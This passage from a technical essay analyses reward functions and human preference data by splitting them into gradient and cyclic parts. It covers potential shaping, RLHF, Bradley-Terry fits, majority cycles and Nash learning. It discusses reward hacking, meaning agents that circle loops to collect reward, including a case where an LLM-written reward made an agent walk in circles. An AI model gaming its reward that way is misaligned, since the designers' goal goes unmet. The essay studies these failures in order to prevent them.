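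One of the objections applies to the decomposition itself. Biehl and colleagues point out that the derivation assumes a particular kind of noise, and that Γ and Q can vary from place to place in nonlinear systems, where the relation used to calculate Q holds only approximately. Friston and colleagues assume that the matrices vary slowly enough to count as constant. They are exactly constant for the flow −x + qJx, so the objection doesn't affect that example of many policies sharing one V. It also doesn't affect the result u = ω + ∇V, which doesn't use the noisy decomposition.

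## What happens to the policy when the cyclic part is removed?

Take the cyclic part out of the ring's reward and only the differences of Φ = (0, 2, 2) remain. Moving from A to B or C then pays 2, moving back to A costs 2, and moving between B and C pays nothing. An agent that learns from these numbers has no reason to circle, although circling is the best policy under the full reward. What it does instead depends on how its objective treats delay. (Algorithms that filter the TD errors are a different matter, since they leave the reward in place.)

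### Three ways to train on the gradient part

Suppose first that γ = 0.9 and the reward is only the gradient part, Φ(s') − Φ(s). From A, the agent can move to B or C, which are equally good under this reward, and it receives 2 either way. Returning to A and leaving again is worth −2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2, while moving between B and C is worth 0, so the agent shuttles between B and C forever. Under the true reward, shuttling alternately gains and loses 1, so it averages 0 per step, compared with 1 for circling. The discounted true return from A falls from 11.40 for circling to 3.47 if the agent goes to B first, or 0.53 if it goes to C first.

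Rearranging the discounted sum shows what this agent maximises:

Σ γᵗ[Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ and so on add up to 1, so the last term is a weighted average of the heights the agent visits. The agent therefore moves to high states and stays there. Starting from A, shuttling gives an average height of 2, compared with 1.40 for circling.

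Suppose the reward is γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The agent then receives 1.8 for moving from A to B or C, −0.2 for moving between B and C, and −2 for moving back to A. This is a shaping reward added to a base reward of zero, so by the shaping theorem every policy has the same return from any given state, which is 0 from A. The agent may circle in the right direction, circle in the wrong direction or wander, depending on its initial values and how it breaks ties. The two rewards differ by (1 − γ)Φ(s'), which is 0.2 for each arrival at B or C, and this difference is the only reason for shuttling between them.

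With no discounting and a fixed number of steps T, the return is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so only the final state matters. Suppose the agent starts at A and takes 100 steps. It ends at B if it circles in the A–B–C direction and at C if it circles the other way. Both routes have a training return of 2, but their true returns are 102 and −98, respectively.

| Objective on the gradient part | What the agent prefers | True reward per step |
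| --- | --- | --- |
| Φ(s') − Φ(s), γ = 0.9 | Shuttling between B and C | 0 |
| γΦ(s') − Φ(s), γ = 0.9 | Nothing, since all policies tie | Anything from −1 to 1 |
| Φ(s') − Φ(s), T steps, no discount | Ending at B or C | Almost anything from −1 to 1 |

Raising the discount factor doesn't help. As γ approaches 1, the advantage of shuttling over circling in the first set-up rises only from 0.60 to 0.67, but the true return lost by shuttling grows from about 8 at γ = 0.9 to about 98 at γ = 0.99.

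### Which tasks lose, and which do not

The loss is largest when the task is repetitive. Suppose a robot loads a parcel at a depot, drives to a customer, delivers the parcel and drives back. Delivery gives a reward of 10, and the other three steps give 0. The robot can also wait anywhere for a reward of 0. The rewards around the loop sum to 10. With equal weights, the closest gradient subtracts 2.5 from the reward for each of the four steps. The potential is then 0 at the depot without a parcel, −2.5 at the depot with one, −5 at the customer's door before delivery and 2.5 there after delivery.

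An agent trained on the differences of this potential at γ = 0.9 makes one delivery and then parks outside the customer's house. The first delivery has a discounted value of −2.5 − 2.25 + 6.08 = 1.33, so it is better than waiting at the depot. Another round from the customer's door is worth −1.31, so it is worse than staying there. Under the true reward, continuing the rounds earned 2.5 per step.

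Patrolling fails in the same way, because the agent settles at the post with the highest score. So does maintenance, where each service returns a machine to an earlier condition and it then wears down again.

What is lost by removing the cyclic part also depends on what counts as the same state. When a walker takes a stride, its legs return to the same posture but its body has moved forward. If the state includes position, a reward for distance covered is a difference of positions and has a potential. If the state contains only posture and speed, the same reward has a positive sum around every stride, so it has no potential. If the delivery robot's state included the number of parcels delivered so far, ten times that number would be a potential. The robot would never return to an earlier state, so its reward would have no cyclic part to remove. However, there would be infinitely many states,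 and the potential would have no upper limit.

When the task is to reach a goal once, removing the cyclic part can leave the reward unchanged. On Murphy's row of cells, where the agent gets 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, the undiscounted gradient part is the whole reward. An agent trained on Φ(s') − Φ(s) at γ = 0.9 therefore still goes straight to the goal.

But this depends on how the designer writes the reward. Suppose the agent instead gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal at the end of a row. Between ordinary cells, moving in either direction gives the same reward, so the closest gradient there is 0. The move into the goal has no reverse, so the gradient matches its −1 exactly. The fitted potential is 0 in every ordinary cell and −1 at the goal, and an agent trained on its differences avoids the goal forever. The step penalties that made the agent hurry were all in the cyclic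 part. A designer who wants a progress reward should choose a potential by hand, such as minus the distance to the goal, rather than project the original reward onto the gradients.

### Loops that nobody intended

The case for removing the cyclic part rests on agents that repeated a loop with positive total reward instead of making the progress their designers wanted. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed towards the goal and paid no penalty when it headed the other way. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting rewards on the half of each lap that brought it closer and losing nothing on the other half. For a distant goal, a circle with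 a radius of 20 metres gives 40 metres of rewarded approach per lap and no net progress. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that circles of a suitable size are very stable on a bicycle, so the exploit was easy to learn.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement so that they had just reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. The boat could return to the same state only because the targets reappeared. If they had stayed down, it would have been in a different state each time it returned to the same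 place.

The two cases need different fixes. The bicycle's reward was meant to measure progress toward the goal, and it would have done so if it had penalized movement away from the goal at the same rate as it rewarded movement toward it. The boat's points never measured progress along the course. Removing their cyclic part would have removed the incentive to circle in the lagoon, but the remaining reward might not have favored finishing the race.

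Language models now write reward functions, and they make the same mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards in Python for agents in small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. Ten forward steps add up to 0.2, which Wang and colleagues give as a typical bonus for picking up the key, and the agent can keep stepping forward until the episode ends.

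This is a single audited case, so it doesn't show how often such loops occur, but Wang and colleagues classify it as reward flooding, one of two kinds of failure that recurred in their audit. The other is misunderstanding the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Over ten training runs on DoorKey-8×8, rewards written in one attempt led to 58.3% success, though results varied very widely between runs. With no extra reward, success was 2.3%.

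The model could also revise its function up to three times after short test runs. A warning appeared when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, a pattern that circling produces. Success rose to 97.6%. A version that kept only the general list of failures to avoid, without the warnings triggered by each run, reached 87.6%, and the difference was within the noise, so the gain may not have come from the warnings. In a stricter comparison, where the first attempt got the same guidance as the revisions, none of six combinations of model and task showed a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The results therefore support telling the model about repeated bonuses more than they support any particular way of detecting them.

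One remedy in this work is a bonus that the agent can collect only once. The generated functions can keep a record throughout an episode of whether they have already given the bonus for the key. When the state includes that record, picking up the key a second time is a different move from picking it up the first time, and the rewarded move is not part of any loop. A one-time bonus can still change which route an agent prefers, as Wang and colleagues point out, so it lacks the guarantee of potential shaping.

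### ViStep-RL: paying for net progress

In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) remove the cyclic part of a progress reward and compare the result with the alternatives. Their agents look at a series of images, use tools such as text recognition, and then answer a question. Each image disappears when the next arrives, so the agent must store what it will need later. In one task, it reads the text in three images and then says which one contained a given word.

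A program breaks each task into subgoals with prerequisites. A subgoal counts as verified when the agent has valid evidence for it and has met all its prerequisites. The score Φ is the weighted share of verified subgoals, from 0 to 1, and during training it also includes partial credit for retrieving some of the required records. If the agent corrupts a stored record, the score drops because the subgoals that depended on that record no longer count as verified. The reward at each step is the change in score, minus a penalty for any error. The penalty equals the average value of one subgoal.

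Chen and colleagues define a progress reward as a function F(x, y) that pays the agent when its score goes from x to y. They call F loop-neutral if the payments add up to zero along every sequence of scores that ends where it began. Their theorem states that F is loop-neutral exactly when

F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x)

for some function h. The proof is the one for the loop test in the first section, with scores in place of states and 0 as the base. Let h(y) = F(0, y). Going from 0 to y and back gives F(y, 0) = −h(y), so going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0. It needs no assumption about which states the agent can reach, because the definition covers every closed sequence of scores, whether or not the task allows it. It also treats two different states with the same score as one point. An agent that loses one subgoal and gains another of equal weight has gone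 round a loop and earns nothing.

ViStep-RL uses h(x) = x, but h(x) = x² would also be loop-neutral and would give more reward for the later subgoals. Without errors, the total reward is the final score minus the initial one. The ring agent with a fixed number of steps had the same kind of objective, which was useless because the value of its task came from completing laps. The objective suits ViStep-RL because the task is to complete a list of subgoals once. Chen and colleagues prove that the total reward can't exceed 1 and reaches 1 only if the agent completes every subgoal without an error.

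The penalties for errors do not cancel around a loop, nor should they. If an agent loses a piece of evidence and regains it, the changes in score cancel, but the agent still receives a penalty for every error along the way. The complete reward therefore keeps a cyclic part that can only be negative.

### Why paying the current score fails

An alternative is to give the agent a reward equal to its current score at every step, so that F(x, y) = y. Staying at a score of x is then a loop with reward x, so an agent can collect reward for doing nothing.

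Chen and colleagues compare two trajectories of T steps. In one, the agent verifies every subgoal except the answer in the first step and then stalls. In the other, it progresses at a constant rate and finishes at the last step. If the reward at each step is the current score, and the answer is worth a share α of the full score, the first trajectory collects T(1 − α) and the second collects (T + 1)/2. Stalling therefore collects more whenever α is below ½ and T exceeds 1/(1 − 2α). With ten equal subgoals and 20 steps, stalling collects 18 and finishing collects 10.5. Rewarding changes in score instead ranks the two correctly, with 0.9 for stalling and 1 for finishing.

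This proves that the current score can be higher for an unfinished task than for a finished one, but not that stalling is the best policy. An agent that answered in the second step would collect 19.9 if the rewards continued to step 20, but only 1.9 if answering ended the episode. In the second case, stalling would be far better.

Verifier errors also do more damage when the reward is the current score rather than the change in score. Suppose the score is wrong by at most 0.05 at each step. Over 20 steps, the total of the current scores can be off by as much as 1. The total of the changes can be off by at most 0.1, because the intermediate errors cancel.

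The experiment used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that takes images and text. All variants began from the same model and had the same training budget and update rule. The figures are the percentages of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal, including the answer.

| Progress reward | 500 tasks | 200 held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in score | 25.8 | 15.5 |
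| None | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| Current score | 22.6 | 12.0 |

On the larger set of 500 tasks, rewarding changes in the score beat rewarding the current score by 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.6. Rewarding the current score did slightly worse than having no progress reward, as one would expect if it rewards stalling. But the effects are small. The 3.2-point gap is 16 tasks, and the interval reflects variation between tasks, not between training runs. The agent without a progress reward also completed fewer tasks than the agent rewarded for changes but verified a larger share of individual subgoals, 54.1% against 51.8%.

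The theorem concerns the total reward over an episode, but ViStep-RL adjusts each action according to the reward for that one step, rescaled against similar actions. Rewards that cancel in the total may not cancel after this rescaling, so the experiment tests the reward together with the update rule.

With the 7-billion-parameter version, the agent rewarded for changes in score completely solved 60.0% of 200 tasks, compared with 53.5% for the agent rewarded only for the final answer. Both agents learned from individual actions, but the second received zero reward for every action before the answer, so it had little to learn from. This is evidence that progress rewards help, but weaker evidence about whether they should be loop-neutral.

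### What "cycle-based" means in RECREG

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares two ways of shaping the training of a backup policy, which takes over when an agent is about to break a safety rule. Both add the discounted difference of a potential, including the one the paper calls cycle-based, so that name does not refer to a cyclic part of the reward.

A small state machine tracks how far the agent has gone towards breaking the rule. The cycle-based potential of a machine state is the number of steps on the shortest path back to the start state. The method adds the shaping term to a cost that the backup policy minimises, so returning to the start state lowers the cost. The other potential is the value of each machine state, calculated with a smaller discount factor.

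Goodall and Belardinelli present learning curves for a single grid world, with a machine of 22 states. The cycle-based potential made learning more stable and reached the best result, while the other potential made learning slightly less stable and settled on a worse policy. The difference was larger with a second algorithm, which subtracts a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour. With that algorithm, the cycle-based potential improved both safety and task reward, but the other led to a policy that was as safe as possible and earned no task reward.

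Potential shaping should leave the best policy unchanged, so the comparison mainly measures how well the agents learn. (The theorem behind this requires a bounded potential, and the cycle-based one is infinite in states where the agent has broken the rule.) The comparison doesn't test whether a cyclic reward is better than a gradient. The task reward in this grid world is cyclic throughout, because the agent gets 1 for reaching a coloured cell, reappears at a random starting point and can do it again. In one set-up, RECREG's agent collected about 26 such rewards in a 250-step episode. The shaping applies to the cost of unsafe behaviour and doesn't change the task reward.

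### Is the repetition the task or a loophole?

The loop sum is positive for both the bicycle's circles and the delivery robot's rounds, so a designer can't use the sum alone to decide whether to remove the cyclic part. The designer has to decide first whether repeating the behavior has value, and only then test the loop sums.

An automatic check that skips the first step can do harm. Wang and colleagues also tested their warning on the simulated running tasks HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the reward is mainly for forward speed and no event counts as success. The program recorded a success rate of zero and, on HalfCheetah, average returns of around 2,000, so it reported reward hacking after every test run. In response, the language model removed useful terms from its reward. The final return on HalfCheetah was 2,040, compared with 2,190 for a reward written in one attempt and 2,215 when the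 false alarm was disabled. The runs varied too much to be sure of either difference.

If repetition is a loophole, it is enough that the rewards around every unintended loop sum to zero or less. Negative sums, such as those from per-step penalties or ViStep-RL's penalties for errors, discourage an agent from wasting time. If repetition is the task, the best long-run policy follows the loop with the highest average reward per step. An unintended loop with a positive sum then doesn't change the best policy as long as its average is lower than the intended loop's, although an agent may still learn a shorter unintended loop first and get stuck in it.

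Suppose the designer of the delivery robot adds a bonus of 1 for picking up a parcel. The robot can then earn 0.5 per step by repeatedly picking up a parcel and putting it down. A delivery round yields 11 in total, or 2.75 per step on the original four-step route, so delivering is still better. But if the customer lives further away and the round takes more than 22 steps, delivering yields less than 0.5 per step, and the robot earns more by lifting the same parcel over and over.

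Subtracting the cyclic part of the whole reward would close this loophole, but it would also stop the deliveries. A better fix is to treat the bonus separately, as a potential that is 1 while the robot carries a parcel and 0 otherwise. The robot then gains 1 for picking up a parcel and loses 1 for putting it down or handing it over (with the discount factor applied as in potential shaping). Lifting and dropping a parcel adds up to zero, and the full round is worth 10 again, however long the route.

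## What is lost when a scalar reward is fitted to circular preferences?

The rewards for language models usually come from people's choices, because nobody has a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from an already trained model, called the reference model. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a number that predicts these choices. The language model is trained to produce answers with high rewards while staying close to the reference model.

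The standard way to link rewards to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which

probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B equal r(A) − r(B), so the reward is a potential on the graph of compared answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that an exact fit exists only if the log-odds pass the loop test from the first section, which requires them to sum to zero around every loop. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, assumes the same formula and so has the same limit.

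A dataset with one comparison per prompt always passes the test for cycles, because a single comparison can't form one. People's preferences may still be circular, but the dataset doesn't include the comparisons that would reveal it.

### A cycle at 70%

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so the log-odds sum to 2.54 around the loop. They would sum to zero if they were differences in a scalar reward, so no reward fits exactly. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards for A, B and C are equal by symmetry, so the model predicts 0.5 for every comparison.

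The usual loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. A model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.611 nats per comparison. With equal rewards, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, which is 0.082 higher. More data or a larger reward model can't reduce this gap, because it comes from using one number per answer.

When the log-odds are small, the excess loss is about one eighth of the mean squared cyclic part, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it (Xing, Proposition 7). This is because, near 50%, a mismatch of x in the log-odds shifts the predicted probability by x/4, which adds 2(x/4)² = x²/8 nats to the loss. For the 70% cycle, the estimate is 0.847²/8 = 0.090, a little above the true 0.082.

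The best fit gives A, B and C equal rewards only if people compare each pair equally often. If they compare A and B twice as often as the other two pairs, it gives A a reward of 0.32, C 0.16 and B 0. This ranking comes entirely from how often each pair is compared. The fit also predicts that 54% of people prefer C to B, when 70% prefer B to C.

### A ranking without an exact fit

If one preference is reversed, so that 70% prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the majorities agree on the ranking A, B, C. There is still no exact fit, because a reward that matched the first two log-odds would predict that 84% prefer A to C. The best-fitting reward predicts 64% for each neighbouring pair and 76% for A against C. Its excess loss is about 0.008 nats, a tenth of the cycle's, and it ranks the answers correctly.

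A scalar reward fails in the two examples for different reasons. A majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle, rules out any ranking that agrees with every majority, while a non-zero loop sum rules out only an exact Bradley-Terry fit. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the reward be higher for whichever answer the majority prefers. They prove that, without ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no majority cycle. Checking triples of answers is enough, because any longer majority cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves.

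Even when a majority ranking exists, the Bradley-Terry fit may not reproduce it. In an example from Xing, with the log-odds set to moderate values, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. A beats both other answers, yet the fit ranks B first. When each pair is compared equally often, the best fit must match each answer's total number of wins, so it ranks answers by their average win rate. B wins 64% of its comparisons, mostly because it beats C so often, while A wins 60%.

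Liu and colleagues give a similar case with five labellers. Two rank the answers y₁, y₂, y₃ and three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. A majority prefers y₃ to each of the others, but y₁ has a higher average win rate (70%, against 60% for y₃), so a policy trained hard on the fitted reward learns to choose y₁.

### How often small panels disagree in a circle

To find out how common majority cycles are, Liu and colleagues suppose that m labellers each rank n answers, with every ranking equally likely. If m and n are both at least 3, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

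The case of three labellers shows where the exponential comes from. Three answers have 6 possible rankings, so three labellers can give 216 combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. A set of 300 answers contains 100 triples that don't overlap. Their orders are independent, so the probability that none of the 100 is a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. By the theorem, a large set of answers almost certainly contains at least one cycle, but the expected share of triples that are cycles stays at 5.6% however many answers there are.

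Assuming random rankings means assuming that all answers are equally good, which is unrealistic. Liu and colleagues also prove the result for the Luce model, in which each answer i has a positive weight λᵢ. A labeller picks the first answer with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If all the weights lie within fixed limits, the bound has the same form, but its constants depend on those limits and on m.

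However, a labeller in this model prefers answer i to answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward ln λ. A scalar reward therefore represents the preferences of the labeller population exactly, and cycles appear in a panel's majorities only because a small panel is a noisy sample. For any fixed set of answers with different weights λ, the majorities of a large enough panel would almost certainly follow the weights and form no cycle. The theorem is therefore an impossibility result only for someone who wants to satisfy the particular panel, not for someone who uses the panel to estimate what a wider population prefers.

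### More features don't remove a cycle

A reward model turns each answer into a list of features, called an embedding, and computes the reward from those features, so two answers with the same features must get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and the agreement cost arises when no scalar reward can match the preferences among the answers that the embedding still distinguishes.

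In one example, three answers form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next with probability 2/3, and each answer has two binary features. With only the first feature, the model can't distinguish the first answer from the third. Averaging over these two answers makes every comparison a tie, so the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison of different answers. With both features, the model can distinguish all three answers, so the embedding loss is zero, but a scalar reward can't fit the cycle, so the agreement cost is 0.057 nats. Adding the second feature therefore shifts the loss from the embedding loss to the agreement cost without changing the total.

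Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of the loop sums. They also tested the split on synthetic data, joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). As the embedding grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate size, so they conclude that a larger embedding can be worse.

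If a larger embedding keeps all the distinctions made by a smaller one, a reward model can reproduce the old reward without using the new features, so the lowest achievable loss can't increase. The embeddings in the synthetic experiments are nested in this way, so any increase in the total there must come from how the reward was fitted or from restrictions on it. The evidence supports the more modest claim that a richer reward model doesn't remove the loss caused by a cycle.

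### How large is the cyclic part in real votes?

Xing measured this loss in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for one. The items being compared are the models themselves, so each log-odds averages over many prompts and voters. After dropping ties and keeping pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, Xing had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The space of possible log-odds then has 31 gradient dimensions and 43 cyclic ones.

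The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the weighted squared size of the log-odds. Some of that is noise, since log-odds estimated from votes generated by an exact Bradley-Terry model won't sum to exactly zero around loops. Xing simulated 2,000 such sets of votes and found an average cyclic share of 2.5%, with 95% of them below 3.5%. The probability of a share at least as high as the observed one under Bradley-Terry was 0.008, so a single score per model doesn't fully explain the votes.

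The effect is very small, though. The best scalar fit loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for noise, compared with 0.119 bits (0.082 nats) for the 70% cycle. The one-eighth rule predicts a loss of 0.0038 bits, close to the measured one. After Xing corrected for the number of loops examined, no single loop of three models stood out, so the result doesn't establish that any particular three models form a majority cycle.

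The evidence also depends on how one treats ties, which were 31% of the votes. Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakened the evidence to p = 0.06, and it disappeared when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes. Averaging over prompts adds another uncertainty, because it can create cycles that no single prompt has and hide cycles that some prompts have. The figure for Arena therefore doesn't measure how circular people's preferences are among several answers to one question.

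### Which policy comes out?

The final step of RLHF maximises the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which penalises the policy for moving away from it. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, give the solution for τ = 1. For any τ it is

probability of answer y ∝ (reference probability of y) × e^(r(y)/τ).

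If all the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is the same for every answer, so the formula returns the reference model. In the 70% cycle, people have clear preferences on every pair, but training on their feedback leaves the model unchanged.

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does not fit a scalar reward. It learns the probability that people prefer one answer to another, then treats training as a game in which two policies each try to produce the preferred answer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing alone. In the 70% cycle, a policy that always answers A loses to one that always answers C 70% of the time. The equilibrium is to give each answer with probability 1/3, and no policy beats this mixture more than half the time.

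When the cycle is uneven, the two approaches can favour different answers. Suppose 90% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. A has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons ranks it first, and RLHF with a very small τ almost always returns A. The Nash mixture gives A probability 2/7, B 1/7 and C 4/7, with the most weight on C because C beats A.

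Koriyama and Liang propose a third method, a Markov chain that repeatedly replaces the current answer with a new one. It draws the new answer from the reference model, but increases the probability of answers that people prefer to the current one. They argue that this is closer than Nash learning to how people refine an answer. They consider Nash learning pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent.

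The following table shows what happens in the 70% cycle if the reference model assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Both games use the log-odds as the payoff.

| Method | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF with equal rewards, any τ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Nash learning with a KL penalty, τ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Markov chain | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Nash learning without a penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

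Both methods that use the pairwise preferences and the reference model make C more likely, because it beats the common answer A, and B less likely, because it loses to A. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the log-odds are close to differences of a scalar, Nash learning and the Markov chain agree to first order, and both stay close to an RLHF solution. If the cyclic part of preferences is usually as small as in the Arena votes, the choice between these methods may matter little.

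Liu and colleagues see the mixture as a way to protect minority views, but it comes from cycles among majorities. They prove that, without ties, Nash learning without a penalty settles on one answer exactly when a majority prefers that answer to each of the others. So if the same 51% of people prefer A to everything else, it always returns A, whatever the other 49% prefer. In the Luce model, the probability that such a majority winner exists goes to zero as the number of answers n grows, at a rate of about 1/√n for three labellers. The comparison with RLHF also assumes that τ is close to zero. With a larger τ, RLHF keeps some of the reference model's variety too.

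### Models that can represent a cycle

Nash learning needs a model that can predict circular preferences. A network can take both answers as input together, but ranking K answers this way takes on the order of K² evaluations. The General Preference Model instead gives each answer a vector v and computes the log-odds of preferring answer i to answer j as vᵢᵀWvⱼ. The matrix W is antisymmetric, so swapping the answers reverses the sign of the log-odds.

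In two dimensions, we can picture the vectors as points on a circle. The log-odds of i over j are k sin(θⱼ − θᵢ), where θᵢ is the angle of point i and k is a constant. Placing A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240° with k = 0.978 reproduces the 70% cycle.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the circle has no position for a fourth answer that beats A, B and C. All three would have to lie less than half a turn ahead of it, but they are spread around the whole circle. Adding dimensions helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle cannot be represented together with an answer that beats all its members.

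Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model adds a scalar reward to the vectors:

log-odds of i over j = r(yᵢ) − r(yⱼ) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

A fourth answer with a high enough reward beats the other three, whatever cycle they form. HRC is meant to learn this split between a gradient part and a cyclic part directly from comparisons. On synthetic data with one dominant answer and a cycle of three, HRC learned faster than the General Preference Model and reached a higher final accuracy.

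The evidence from ordinary preference data is weaker. These are average accuracies on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick good answers out of several candidates.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best HRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

HRC's gains are about as large as the differences between its own versions. With Llama and four-dimensional vectors, removing the rule that vectors have length 1 raised the average from 70.67 to 71.25, above the best score in the table. Huang and colleagues highlight HRC's advantage on questions with several equally good answers. For Llama, the scores are 74.51 and 73.53, a difference that seems to be one question, because every score they report in this category is a multiple of 1/102. Bradley-Terry did better in mathematics with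 both base models.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from representing cycles. The vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In a trained HRC model the average was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half the length of a single vector, so the vector term also contains a scalar score, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

They then used the preference models to train language models by self-play, with other language models as judges. Using the small Gemma model for preferences, HRC with a new training schedule won 46.8% of comparisons on the benchmark Arena-Hard, against 40.9% for Bradley-Terry with the standard schedule. But the new schedule gives the scalar term extra weight and multiplies the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t in round t, which is 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, HRC with this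 schedule scored 1.75 points higher than HRC with full cyclic weight. So some of the best results came from training that gave the cyclic term less weight.

### Are cycles errors or disagreements?

Someone with circular preferences who will pay a little to swap answer B for A, then A for C, then C for B ends up with the answer they started with and less money. The circularity doesn't get them a better outcome either, because a consistent ordering could put the same outcome first. Some cycles may also come from the way people are asked. Someone can't express circular preferences when ranking A, B and C in a single list, but may do so when comparing them two at a time. These are reasons to treat a cycle as an error and keep only the closest scalar reward.

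Xing describes how inattention can produce such errors even if people have a consistent reward in mind. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention people give the pair, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first answer. A 50–50 split may mean that the answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw nobody noticed. However many choices we collect, we can't separate true rewards from attention and habits using the choices alone.

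Without the habit term, though, inattention can weaken a majority but never reverse it. It can produce a non-zero loop sum, as in Xing's example where the fit puts B above A, but a majority cycle must come from something else, such as habits, a small sample or real disagreement.

Disagreement between people can make their combined preferences circular even when nobody makes an error. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority of two to one prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. A scalar reward fitted to these preferences gives all three answers the same number, as if everyone were indifferent.

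Milder disagreement can also break the Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose half the population has rewards of 2, 0 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half has 2, 2 and 0. Each half fits the model exactly. In the whole population, 69% prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C. A scalar reward fitted to those two figures would predict that 83% prefer A to C, but the true figure is 88%.

When a cycle comes from disagreement within a group, removing it hides information a decision-maker would want. Suppose the group's majority preferences among three answers are circular. If the group votes on two of them and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. A single ordering also gives a verdict where the group has none, and a powerful system that maximises a mistaken ordering could do more harm than one that leaves such questions open. But a system often has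 to act. If it can give a benefit to only one of two people, it needs a way to weigh their interests, and recording the disagreement doesn't provide one.

A cycle may also mean that the description of the options leaves something out. If a person prefers eating to resting before lunch and resting to eating afterwards, the apparent reversal disappears once the state includes hunger. Similarly, the apparent inconsistency of someone who values variety disappears if the items compared are sequences of events instead of single events.

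Better data can help identify the source of a cycle. Asking more people reduces sampling noise, and asking the same people about all the pairs shows whether each person is consistent. Xing also suggests recording how long people take. In an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried a little (0.035 bits). This was a perceptual task with a correct answer, so we don't yet know whether response times are as useful when people judge text.

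### Tasks with no scalar Markov reward

A reward on transitions can sum to any value around a loop, so it can represent circular preferences that a score on answers can't. But even a transition reward can't express some tasks if it has to be a single number that depends only on the current move.

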